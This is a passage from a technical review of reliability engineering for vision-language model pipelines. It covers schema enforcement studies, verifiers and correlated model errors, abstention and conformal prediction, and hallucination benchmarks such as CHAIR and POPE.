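| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompt only | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Enforced schema | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
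| Gemma-2-2B | Prompt only | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Enforced schema | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema fixed every format error but few others. The differences in semantic success for GPT-OSS, Qwen and Llama were small enough that they could be due to chance. Unsafe acceptances fell significantly for Llama and Gemma, by 5.0 and 3.3 percentage points, but remained common.

Gemma unsafely accepted 41.7% of all 300 requests, but the unsafe acceptances occurred only in the five categories that involve allergies, diets or unavailable items. Those categories contain 150 requests, and Gemma accepted about 125 of them, or 83%, unsafely. Every unsafe acceptance was in a valid format. In one, a customer with a peanut allergy asked for satay noodles and the model accepted the order.

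GPT-OSS made less serious errors. Under the enforced schema, it got 18.7% of the requests wrong, but it chose the right status for 98.7% and accepted none unsafely, so most of its errors were in the details. For example, the strict scoring counts an omitted default size as a failure. The model was perfect on quantities and unavailable items, but got only 37% of the requests with dietary conflicts fully correct.

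The other models made errors that a schema doesn't catch. When a customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen ordered two with avocado. When another ruled out dairy and then asked for cheese sauce on the fries, Qwen accepted the order. The rates show that validity and correctness can be almost unrelated, but they don't predict how often a real restaurant would receive wrong orders, because Li wrote the requests from templates and used one prompt, one provider and no frontier model. Li recommends checking each order against the menu and safety rules in code, and not executing it if a check fails.

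A similar gap appears with stronger models and longer texts. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meetings into a given schema. The models received the documents and meetings as text transcripts, so difficulty processing images or audio could not explain their errors. GPT-5.4 answered nearly all of the encyclopedia questions in a valid format, but only 48.6% of its answers were correct in every field.

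The best model for each type of source got 83.0% of individual values right for encyclopedia passages, 67.2% for documents and 23.7% for meetings. The scoring is strict. "United States" counts as wrong where the reference answer is "American", and items listed in a different order lose points. But many errors were real. In one meeting, participants discussed a product for people aged 15 to 35, and a model recorded the range as 25 to 35. No format check could detect this mistake, because 25 to 35 is a plausible age range and was in the right field.

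Singh and colleagues also tested whether having the provider enforce the schema made a difference, using three models on the meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. The share of valid outputs rose for the two Gemini models but unexpectedly fell for GPT-5.4, from 86.9% to 80.8%. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer, because an answer that is cut off is invalid even if every token in it was permitted. A pipeline should therefore validate the finished output even when the provider promises to enforce the schema.

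### Why tests of format constraints disagree

Tests on small models have given conflicting results on whether enforcing an output format improves accuracy. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters short problems such as two-step arithmetic. Enforcing a schema with a single answer field, rather than only asking for JSON in the prompt, raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. Chavan found the opposite with five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Using XGrammar to enforce the format raised the accuracy of the values written by the smallest Llama model from 77.1% to 98.6%.

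Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers counted correct answers. Ray's 19.7% includes correct answers inside broken JSON, which no program could have used. If only usable correct answers count, the prompt-only mode and the enforced schema scored almost the same, at 12.0% and 11.0%. On a receipt-reading task, by contrast, Chavan's scoring gave no credit for correct prices in the wrong format. Two models scored zero because they wrote the prices as text, for example with quotation marks around 4.98, and scored 100% once the grammar forced them to write numbers.

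The tasks also differed in how much working they required. Copying a price from a receipt takes none, but arithmetic does, and an answer-only schema leaves no space for it. In Ray's arithmetic problems, enforcement cut the share of correct answers from 32.2% to 5.3%. In a smaller follow-up with four models, the answer-only schema scored 26.8% across all tasks. Adding a field for the reasoning raised that to 36.5%, and letting the model reason freely before converting its answer to the required format raised it to 40.7%. The follow-up used only 20 examples for each type of task, so the exact figures are uncertain, but their order is what one would expect if the lack of working space caused much of the loss in accuracy.

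Two other papers distinguish between asking for a format and enforcing it. *The Format Tax* (2026) attributes most of the lost accuracy to the request, because constrained and unconstrained decoding differ little when both use the same prompt asking for a format. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that when the prompt and the grammar describe the same format, masking removes only invalid outputs and should do no harm. In its experiments, constrained decoding consistently did better than unconstrained decoding under those conditions, although reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning in free text.

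This makes one of Ray's results hard to explain by masking alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid both with only a prompt and with an enforced schema, but 91.5% were correct with only a prompt, compared with 48.0% with the schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A mask that blocked only invalid text would have had almost nothing to block, because the unconstrained entries were already valid.

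The enforced format therefore probably allowed fewer outputs than the validity check did, or something else differed between the two modes. Decoding software, for example, often fixes field order and spacing, which a validity check ignores. Ray also found that the accuracy of another small model, SmolLM2, depended on which program served it. The calendar result is a good reason to test the exact combination of model, prompt, schema and software that a pipeline will use, but it doesn't show that enforcing a format generally halves accuracy.

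Constraints help most when a model can produce the right answer but often breaks the format. SmolLM2 gained accuracy in Ray's main test because it was poor at writing JSON without constraints. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) reports a more extreme case with Dream-7B, which fills in tokens in varying order instead of left to right. Its accuracy at writing commands for other software fell from 63.9% to 22.3% when it sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Constrained decoding recovered most of the loss.

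Enforcing the format helps stronger models less, because they rarely break it, and the tests by Li and by Singh and colleagues found little harm from it. A reasonable default is to let the model reason first and enforce the schema only on its final answer.

### What a schema guarantees

If the software works correctly and the answer is complete, an enforced schema guarantees that every required field is present, that there are no unexpected fields, and that each value has the right type and comes from the permitted list or range. For the kitchen camera, later code will then always find "yes", "no" or "unclear" as the answer about the pan, so the alert rule never has to interpret a sentence.

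The schema contains no information about the image, so it allows both "yes" and "no" whether or not there is a pan. The model can return "unclear" only if the schema includes that option, and even then it may not do so when the picture is too dark.

A stricter schema can rule out some errors, but the model may make others instead. In one of Chavan's tasks, the model had to issue two commands, one to search the web and one to send an email. The smallest Qwen model issued only the search, which the schema allowed because it required at least one command. Requiring both would have prevented this omission, but not an empty or irrelevant email. A small Llama model issued both commands, but the body of its email contained only the numbers 1 to 5.

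A stricter schema can make an error harder to find. In OrderBench, a customer asked for a burger with pineapple, which wasn't on the menu, and Qwen accepted pineapple as an extra. If the schema had listed the permitted extras, Qwen could not have written "pineapple". It might have correctly asked the customer what to do, or it might have ordered a plain burger. A check against the menu would catch the pineapple but not the plain burger, because nothing in that order shows that the customer asked for pineapple.

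## Checking an answer before acting on it

A schema checks only the form of an answer, so a pipeline also needs a verifier to check whether the answer is true. Verifiers range from a few lines of code to a person looking at the image. How much a verifier helps depends largely on whether it fails in the same cases as the model.

### What a verifier removes and what it costs

Suppose a model errs on 5% of cases. A verifier that misses 20% of those errors leaves 1% of all cases wrong (0.05 × 0.20). One that fails on many of the same cases as the model, and so misses 70% of its errors, leaves 3.5% wrong. The relevant miss rate is the one on this particular model's errors. A verifier that catches 80% of randomly planted errors may do much worse on real ones if they come from poor lighting or unusual angles that confuse the verifier too.

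Verifiers also reject correct answers. For 1,000 cases, of which the model gets 50 wrong:

| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Misses 20% of errors, rejects 4% of correct answers | 10 | 38 | 1.1% |
| Misses 20% of errors, rejects 10% of correct answers | 10 | 95 | 1.2% |
| Misses 70% of errors, rejects 4% of correct answers | 35 | 38 | 3.7% |

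The verifier that rejects 10% of correct answers stops 40 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, so it is worth using only if acting on a wrong answer does at least 2.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. This threshold rises as the model improves. If the model erred on only 1% of cases, the same verifier would stop 8 wrong answers and 99 correct ones, and the threshold would be about 12. A verifier that helps a pipeline can therefore harm it after the model is upgraded.

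### Rules and look-ups

The simplest verifiers are rules in ordinary code. They can check an answer against a catalogue, as a restaurant could check OrderBench's orders against its menu, or check one part of an answer against another. They are fast and predictable but have no access to the image.

Microsoft's image-tagging pipeline passes the output of GPT-4.1 through ten stages of rule-based checks. The model receives background about each scene, such as a list of characters, which makes it more likely to report characters who aren't in the picture. The prompt therefore instructs it to mark whether each character and prop is visible. Code then deletes everything the model marks as not visible, keeps what it marks as uncertain, and replaces any value outside the permitted list with "unknown". According to Microsoft, the prompt handles most cases and the rules catch the remaining 5–10%, in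 which the background information overrode what was in the image.

But the visibility filter removes only items that the model itself has marked as not visible. If the model lists an imaginary sword and marks it as visible, the sword goes into the catalogue. Microsoft's published results are search-relevance scores, which don't show how many of these hallucinations remain.

Comparing parts of an answer can be useful because current models contradict themselves. In *From Seeing to Reporting*, Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026) had models list every shape in 50 crowded synthetic scenes and also state how many there were of each type. GPT-6.1 wrote a perfect list for 20 scenes, but its stated counts were wrong in 19 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote perfect lists for 39 scenes and stated wrong counts in all of them. Using code to count the listed shapes instead cut the counting error by 71–84%. A fuller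 version of the method made little difference on aerial and document images, where the lists left objects out.

A look-up can also stop a later stage from receiving a word it wasn't trained on. *VLA²* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated robot whose action model recognizes only the object names in its training data. When a request contains an unfamiliar name, a language model has to choose a replacement from a list of those names or return "NONE", and code ignores any reply that isn't on the list. In one example, "blue white porcelain bowl" became "black bowl". The look-up guarantees that any replacement is a name the action model recognizes, but the name may not fit the object. Without these replacements, the success rate on the hardest tasks fell from 76.2% to 51.2%. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned several parts of the system, so it isn't a pure example of using models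 without fine-tuning.

### An independent object detector

An object detector can check an answer against the image. Given a name, an open-vocabulary detector returns boxes where the object might be, each with a score. One score is weak evidence, because it depends on the wording of the query and because background texture can produce a high value. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, therefore query the detector four times about each object that a VLM mentions. For a bench, the queries are "bench", "a photo of bench", "an image containing bench" and "bench in the scene". If there really is a bench, all four should lead to the same place. The check works as follows:

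1. Code averages the best score from each query. Call this average A.
2. It compares the best boxes from the four queries and links any two whose shared area is at least half of the total area they cover. It then takes the largest linked group.
3. It computes the spatial evidence B = ρ × u × d. Here ρ is the share of the four queries in the group, u is the average overlap between the group's boxes, and d measures how clearly each best box beat the runner-up, from 0.5 for a tie to nearly 1.
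4. The final score is √(A × B), which is low if either kind of evidence is weak. Code deletes objects that score below a fixed threshold.

For a real bench, A might be 0.55, with all four boxes in one group, an average overlap of 0.9 and d = 0.8. B is then 0.72 and the final score is 0.63. For an imaginary bench, A might be 0.35, with two of the four boxes in the group, an average overlap of 0.6 and d = 0.6. B is then 0.18 and the final score is 0.25.

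Ren and colleagues tested the check on captions that LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote for 500 photographs. The share of captions with at least one hallucinated object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of objects at random lowered the share to 43.4%, so more than a third of the improvement could have come from mentioning fewer objects. Of the 1,531 mentions that the researchers could classify, only 373 were hallucinations. The check rejected 464 mentions in total, so it must have deleted dozens of mentions of real objects.

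For yes-or-no questions, the detector's evidence shifts the VLM's answer instead of replacing it. On one difficult set, a moderate shift corrected 240 errors and introduced 109. A stronger shift corrected more errors but also introduced more, reducing the net gain from 131 to 86. On easier questions, where the absent objects were chosen at random, the check lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 90.3% to 88.5%. This drop suggests that a more accurate current model would gain less from the check than LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023.

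The check adds only about 0.4 seconds per image, but it depends on the detector, which has difficulty with small or half-hidden objects. If an image contains two similar mugs, the four queries may find different ones and make both look doubtful. In captions, the check examines only objects the VLM mentioned, so it cannot restore one the VLM left out.

### A second look by a vision-language model

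A VLM can also check a detector's output. In the robot system of Pätzold and colleagues, a VLM lists the objects in view and a detector draws a box for each. A box may show the wrong object or none of those listed, and the robot would then track something that isn't there. Code therefore crops the image to each box and has a VLM identify which listed object, if any, the crop shows. The code accepts the box if the answer matches the original label. It can correct the label if the answer is a different object that has no box yet, and it rejects most other boxes.

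In 2025 results with GPT-4o, this step raised precision from 0.49 to 0.64 and lowered recall from 0.43 to 0.36. Treating these figures as simple counts, wrong reports fell by about 55% and correct ones by about 16%. That is a good trade for a robot that has to find any one of several cups, but not for a camera that has to detect every unattended pan. The step also took 7.7 of the 17.8 seconds per update.

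The choice of checking model can affect recall much more than precision. In an earlier test on 100 photographs, Pätzold and colleagues found that GPT-4o rejected 47% of the boxes and InternVL2.5-38B rejected 77%. Precision was almost the same, at 0.68 and 0.67, but recall was 0.32 with GPT-4o and 0.16 with InternVL, so the stricter model had mainly discarded more correct boxes.

NVIDIA's warehouse system applies a similar check to events. Tracking software flags a possible near miss whenever a pedestrian and a forklift come within a set distance. Many of these events are routine, so a general-purpose VLM checks each clip and confirms the event only if the forklift would have hit or narrowly missed the pedestrian had that person stood still. Because the VLM receives only flagged clips, it cannot find near misses that the tracker overlooked. If the tracker flags 90% of near misses and the VLM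 confirms 90% of those, the system reports 81% of all near misses.

NVIDIA's *Alert Verification Performance* reports that, in an older release, the VLM took an average of about 2 seconds to judge a clip, or 5.7 seconds when several alerts arrived together. Fetching a live clip took another 3.7 seconds, so the check is fast enough for a safety log but too slow for stopping a forklift.

### The same model again, or a different one

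The easiest way to check an answer is to ask the same model again and look for disagreement. This works badly if the model repeats its mistakes. Shi and colleagues tested it on a task in which a model had to click the item in a screenshot that matched an instruction. Between 64% and 83% of a model's errors recurred on a second call.

Comparing GPT-6.1's first and second answers flagged 17% of its errors, while comparing its answers with those of a cheaper model flagged 61%. For a model that errs on 5% of cases, those rates would leave about 4.2% and 2.0% of cases wrong and unflagged. But the test included only 23 errors, and comparison with the cheaper model flagged more items overall. When both methods flagged the same share of items, comparison with the cheaper model caught nine errors, and comparing GPT-6.1's own two answers caught six.

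### Should the guard differ in kind?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that builders should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and place guards around them that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". They reason that engineers know how conventional software works and can show why it is safe, whereas a neural network may contain a huge number of individually rare defects that neither prompts nor fine-tuning will fully remove. They concede that checking perception may itself require AI.

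*GURU* (2026), a position paper on automation in critical engineering, has no experiments but draws on established practice. It describes the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified component runs the system until it approaches the limits of safe operation, and a decision module then switches control to a simpler, verified fallback. *GURU* also reports that in nuclear plants the main concern about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the usual defense is to use different designs. Asking one VLM twice amounts to running two identical copies, so both answers can contain the same error.

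A second model may repeat the first model's mistakes, even if it comes from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to overrate less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

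Models' errors can overlap more on specialized material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors, though weak models outvoting strong ones could also explain part of it.

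Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, compared the results of 17 open-weight VLMs from eight families on the same questions. The correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By one statistical measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. On 2.5% of questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was usually right.

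These correlations make it possible to estimate how many errors a second model would miss. If both models err at rate e and their results have correlation r, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

e + r × (1 − e)

If each model errs in 5% of cases (e = 5%), the chance that the second model is wrong when the first is wrong is 5% for independent models, 55% for models from different families and 69% for models from the same family. Two wrong models always agree on a yes-or-no question, so comparing their answers would miss errors in 0.25%, 2.8% and 3.4% of cases. The estimate is rough, because the models Bugaud tested erred far more than 5% of the time and ambiguous questions may have raised the correlation between their errors.

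However, *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) found low error correlations between VLMs with different architectures on college-level questions, and high correlations only between those with the same architecture. This may be partly because it included older models such as InternVL2, since the result by Kim, Garg and colleagues suggests that less accurate models make more varied mistakes. So a second model from another family is probably a better check than a second call to the same model, but the two models' errors may not be independent.

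This evidence supports Bloomfield and Rushby's demand for diversity, but it also shows that using a different brand of model isn't enough to meet it. In the kitchen, a heat sensor above the hob would be a better check than another VLM, because it can detect the heat of a pale flame that looks like a reflection. The sensor could also fail, for example because of a flat battery, but its failures would be unlikely to coincide with the VLM's. Many questions can't be checked with such a sensor. For example, only a camera can find the keys, unless they have a radio tag.

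### A person

A person can use knowledge that no rule contains, such as the fact that someone in the household is only drying a pan. But people are slow and can check only a few cases. If the kitchen pipeline sent 5% of its 8,640 daily frames to a person, they would have 432 to check each day. If it sent only its warnings, at twelve a month, they would have about three a week.

The reviewer needs to see the frame as well as the model's conclusion, because they can't check "pan on a lit hob" without it. They will still miss some errors, because a frame too dark for the VLM may also be too dark for a person, and a reviewer who sees 19 correct answers for every wrong one may stop looking closely. Mixing in some frames whose answers are known to be wrong shows how many errors the reviewer misses.

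### Retries, fallbacks and failing closed

When an answer fails a check, the pipeline needs a rule for what to do next. Zhao and colleagues allow the language model in their robot system one automatic retry. After a second failure, the system switches to a hard-coded fallback or, if necessary, stops. When the planner fails, code adds a sentence to the prompt describing the problem, such as a missing list of objects, before the retry. These checks mainly catch output that code can't use, so a plan that code can read would pass even if it named the wrong bowl.

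A second call with the same input would correct at most about a third of a model's wrong clicks, based on how often errors recurred in tests by Shi and colleagues. Changing the input can help more. When they made a second call on an enlarged part of each screenshot, misses fell by 65% for Gemini 3.8 and 41% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, but not significantly for GPT-6.1. Voting over three clicks reduced misses by at most 13%.

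Retries need a limit because each one gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong answer. Suppose a model keeps answering a difficult case wrongly, and the verifier has an independent 20% chance of accepting each wrong answer. The chance that it accepts one within three tries is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

A verifier can also stop a system that is working. In VLA², a fine-tuned VLM must judge each step finished before the robot can start the next. When Zhao and colleagues removed several other parts of the system, the verifier repeatedly judged the first step unfinished, and the success rate on five of the ten hardest tasks fell to zero. The results don't show how many of these judgments were wrong. The verifier can also be too lenient. It is prompted to check whether the robot has lifted the named object "or anything else", so lifting the wrong object counts as success.

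A pipeline that fails closed takes no action when a check fails or cannot be completed. This is a sensible default for a robot arm or a door lock, where an unnecessary action can do harm, but it may be dangerous for an alarm. If the kitchen's VLM service went down for an hour, a pipeline that dropped unchecked frames would raise no alarms during that hour. Telling the household that monitoring has stopped would be safer.

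If the video is missing or code can't read the VLM's reply, NVIDIA's system labels the event "verification-failed" and keeps it, along with the reason. But if the view is too poor to judge, the VLM is instructed to answer "No Near Miss", and the system labels the event as rejected. A blocked camera view therefore gets the same label as a safe encounter. A third answer for unclear footage would distinguish the two cases.

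### Abstention

Abstention means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. The usual method is a confidence threshold. The model or another program gives each answer a confidence score, and code uses only answers that reach the threshold. Raising it usually lowers the error rate but leaves more cases unanswered. For an invented set of 1,000 frames, the trade might look like this:

| Threshold | Share of frames answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
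|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50 | 5.0% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 27 | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 7 | 1.0% |
| 0.99 | 40% | 2 | 0.5% |

Plotting the error rate against the share of frames answered gives a risk-coverage curve. In this example, raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 prevents five errors but makes the model skip 300 more frames. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at about 5% however many frames the model skipped.

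A confidence threshold can't remove confident errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows examples in which three independently trained VLMs gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while ignoring the relevant part of the image. Neither a threshold nor a vote among the three models would have caught these errors. The examples were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are.

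Current models differ greatly in how readily they decline to answer. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, as a share of the factual questions it doesn't answer correctly. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In late October, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

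These rates cover only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so its overall error rate is lower. If two models each answered 60% of questions correctly, one with a guessing rate of 59% would answer about 24% of all questions wrongly, and one with a rate of 4% would get 1.6% wrong. The test covers facts rather than images, so a builder still has to measure how often a model chooses "unclear" when a frame really is unclear.

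The rest of the pipeline has to handle abstentions sensibly. In the kitchen, one "unclear" after 29 frames of an unattended pan would reset the warning rule's count and delay the warning by another five minutes. Leaving the count unchanged for unclear frames would avoid this.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the correct answer. To locate the keys, for example, a builder could proceed as follows:

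1. Collect 99 frames and have a person record where the keys are in each.
2. For each frame, take the probability that the model gave to the true place and subtract it from 1. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate, such as 10%. Sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.90, which is the 90th. Suppose it is 0.70.
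4. For each new frame, return every place to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.70, or 0.30.

If the model gives 0.55 to "beside the kettle", 0.35 to "on the table" and less than 0.30 to everything else, the set contains the first two places. The system can then reply "Beside the kettle or on the table". For a question like "is there a pan on the burner?", a set containing both "yes" and "no" rules out neither answer, so the pipeline should abstain.

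The guarantee comes from ranking the new frame's result together with those of the 99 labeled frames. If the new frame comes from the same source as the labeled ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the set includes the true place. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model will produce large sets that do little to narrow down the place.

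The 90% guarantee is an average over all frames. If a fifth of frames are dark, the sets could contain the true place in 95% of bright frames but only 70% of dark ones. The guarantee also doesn't mean that 90% of single-answer sets are correct.

The method assumes that new frames and labeled frames are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Ninety-nine consecutive frames from the kitchen would cover less than 17 minutes and provide little information about other days. Even a well-chosen sample stops being representative when the light changes in winter, someone moves the camera, or the provider changes the model. *GURU* similarly notes that uncertainty estimates in general get worse when the data change, which is when an independent check matters most. Labeling a few new frames each week would show whether the sets still contain the true place about 90% of the time.

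## Hallucinated objects

A VLM may report a pan on a bare hob because the image is too dark to show the hob clearly, or because its training leads it to expect a pan there. A better camera would help only in the first case. Much of the research on these causes relies on two older tests, CHAIR and POPE, whose scores are easy to misread.

### CHAIR and POPE

CHAIR counts the objects a model mentions in free descriptions that are absent from the image, whereas POPE uses direct yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present (*Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, 2026).

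CHAIR dates from 2018. Code searches each caption for the names of 80 common types of object and compares them with the objects that people have recorded for the same photograph. This gives two scores:

- CHAIRᵢ = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRₛ = captions that mention at least one absent object / all captions

Suppose a VLM describes four kitchen frames and mentions 20 objects. Three of them are not in the frames, and two of those three are in the same caption, so two of the four captions contain an error. CHAIRᵢ is 3/20, or 15%, and CHAIRₛ is 2/4, or 50%. CHAIRₛ tends to rise with caption length, because each extra object is another chance to be wrong. Neither score counts objects the model leaves out, so a model that named only the most obvious object in each frame would score very well.

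POPE, which Hossain and colleagues used to test CAPSTONE, dates from 2023. Its usual version has 500 photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects come in three sets: random ones, the ones most common in the whole photo collection, and the ones that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, published counts for 17 open-weight models. Two of them did as follows on the third set, which is the hardest:

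| | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Object present, answer "yes" | 1,402 | 1,195 |
| Object present, answer "no" | 98 | 305 |
| Object absent, answer "yes" | 361 | 64 |
| Object absent, answer "no" | 1,139 | 1,436 |
| Precision | 1,402/1,763 = 79.5% | 1,195/1,259 = 94.9% |
| Recall | 1,402/1,500 = 93.5% | 1,195/1,500 = 79.7% |
| Share of "yes" answers | 1,763/3,000 = 58.8% | 1,259/3,000 = 42.0% |

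POPE's main score, F1, combines precision and recall. The two models score almost the same, at 85.9% and 86.6%, although InternVL reported more than five times as many objects that were not there. The difference is visible in the share of "yes" answers, which would be 50% for an accurate model because half of POPE's questions are about objects that are present. That balance is artificial. A camera sees most objects only occasionally, so InternVL's errors would cause many more false alarms in practice.

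### Corrections to the old tests

Many of POPE's official answers are wrong or unclear. Neuhaus and Hein had two people recheck all 500 photographs. They found that 9.3% of the official "yes" answers should have been "no" and that another 13.8% of those questions had no clear answer. In one photograph, the object labeled a motorcycle was a scooter. Of the official "no" answers, only 1.7% were wrong and 4.3% unclear, typically because someone had overlooked a person in the background. Correcting the answers moved InternVL2.5-26B from first to tenth by average F1 and Ovis2-4B from third to first.

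Good models now make too few errors on POPE for it to rank them reliably. *DASH* (2025) rechecked the models' remaining false "yes" answers and found that 22.6% of them were ambiguous. POPE scores from before 2025 are therefore mainly of historical interest.

*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, October 2026) describes another problem with CHAIR. A caption can mention an object without claiming that it is there, as with the people in "a bench for people to sit on", a ship in a painting, or the objects in "no cars are visible" and "possibly a remote control". CHAIR ignores the wording and counted 46–54% of such mentions as hallucinations. THRONE, a later measure, uses a language model to judge whether the caption implies that the object is there. It handled mentions like "no cars" much better, but still miscounted about half of all such mentions.

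Object mentions that are not actual claims, such as those hedged with "possibly", hardly affected the score of LLaVA-1.5, on which researchers tested many remedies. They made up about 2% of what CHAIR counted as its hallucinations, compared with 28–37% for four newer open-weight models, which hedge more. When Hsu and colleagues counted only actual claims, 28.2% of LLaVA-1.5's claims were false, against 5.7–8.9% for the newer models. A remedy that only stopped a model from making hedged mentions could therefore improve its CHAIR score without preventing any hallucinations. GPT-4o sorted the mentions into claims and non-claims, and agreed with human annotators about 91% of the time.

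CHAIR and POPE also don't measure errors such as a wrong color or a misread sign. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition on a harder task, in which a program has to mark the exact characters of an answer that are wrong and classify the error as an invention, a wrong description, misread text, a wrong count or something else. The 20,000 answers, in four languages, came from a dataset built for *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (Mickus, Savelli and colleagues, 2026), and three people annotated each answer. People wrote 1,600 of the answers with deliberate mistakes, so this part of the test doesn't depend on the errors any particular model tends to make. The annotators did not mark expressions of uncertainty as errors.

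One of the scores divides the number of characters that both the program and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. If the annotators marked "a cat on the chair" and the program marked only "cat", the score would be 3/18, or 0.17, even though the program had found the imaginary cat. The best of 27 teams averaged 0.51 out of 1 on this score across the four languages. Many of the pictures and questions came from sets designed to provoke mistakes, so ordinary answers may be easier to check. Still, no entry was accurate enough to delete wrong words from a VLM's answer without supervision. The ranking was also uncertain, since the leading team's position ranged from first to tenth when Vázquez and colleagues resampled the English test.

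### Language priors

A language prior is a model's tendency, learned in training, to give certain answers regardless of the image. In an example from *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5 answered "seven" when given a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and gave the same answer without the picture.

Ren, Yu and colleagues tested whether such priors explain hallucinations in general. They took the POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly and gave them to its vision encoder, which converts the image into numbers. The encoder alone answered 83% of them correctly. The researchers conclude that the encoder detects the objects and that the language part of the model causes the errors.

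The reported precision and recall imply that the object was present in about 82% of these cases, so most of LLaVA's errors were denials of real objects. They also imply that the encoder answered "yes" about 96% of the time. The result is weaker than it looks, because always answering "yes" would have been right in about 82% of these cases. When the object was absent, the encoder was right only about 15% of the time, so the experiment provides little evidence that the encoder could have prevented LLaVA from inventing an object.

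A second experiment compared the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the image. On a scale where 0 means identical, the average difference was 0.28 when LLaVA answered correctly and 0.11 when it answered wrongly, so the image had less influence on the wrong answers. This fits the idea that priors cause errors, but the model may instead rely on its prior because the object is blurred or tiny and the image provides little evidence to weigh against it.

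Newer models can produce a description from priors alone. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested, when asked about pictures that were never supplied, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. In a pipeline, a failed upload could therefore produce a normal-looking answer instead of an error.

Vision-language models (VLMs) that hallucinate objects may still use the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open-weight models on questions that are hard to answer from text alone. The models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5–9% without it. A model can confidently describe an image it wasn't given and get almost all of it wrong.

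### Objects that usually appear together

A model that detects a kettle in a kitchen may also report a toaster that isn't there, because kitchens often have both. Ren, Yu and colleagues show one case in which a VLM added a suitcase and a truck to its description of a photograph of a taxi.

POPE's three sets of absent objects provide a rough measure of this effect. Out of 1,500 questions in each set, InternVL2.5-26B wrongly answered "yes" to 60 about random objects, 229 about common ones and 361 about ones that often appear with the objects in the picture. But some of the objects in the last group were in the pictures, and the annotators had missed them. With corrected labels, the model's rate of false "yes" answers was about 7% on the random set and 18% on the other two combined, compared with 4% and 20% before. The effect is smaller with the corrected labels but still considerable. The combined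 figure doesn't separate objects that are common everywhere from those that go with a particular scene.

### Longer answers

VLMs also invent more objects as their answers get longer. Chytas, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ReCo*, asked an older model, InstructBLIP, to describe photographs and varied the maximum length:

| Maximum length in tokens | Captions with an absent object (CHAIRₛ) | Mentioned objects that are absent (CHAIRᵢ) |
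|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| 64 | 22.0% | 8.3% |
| 128 | 37.4% | 11.8% |
| 256 | 37.2% | 12.2% |

Longer captions mention more objects, which explains part of the rise in the first score but not why the share of those objects absent from the image more than doubled.

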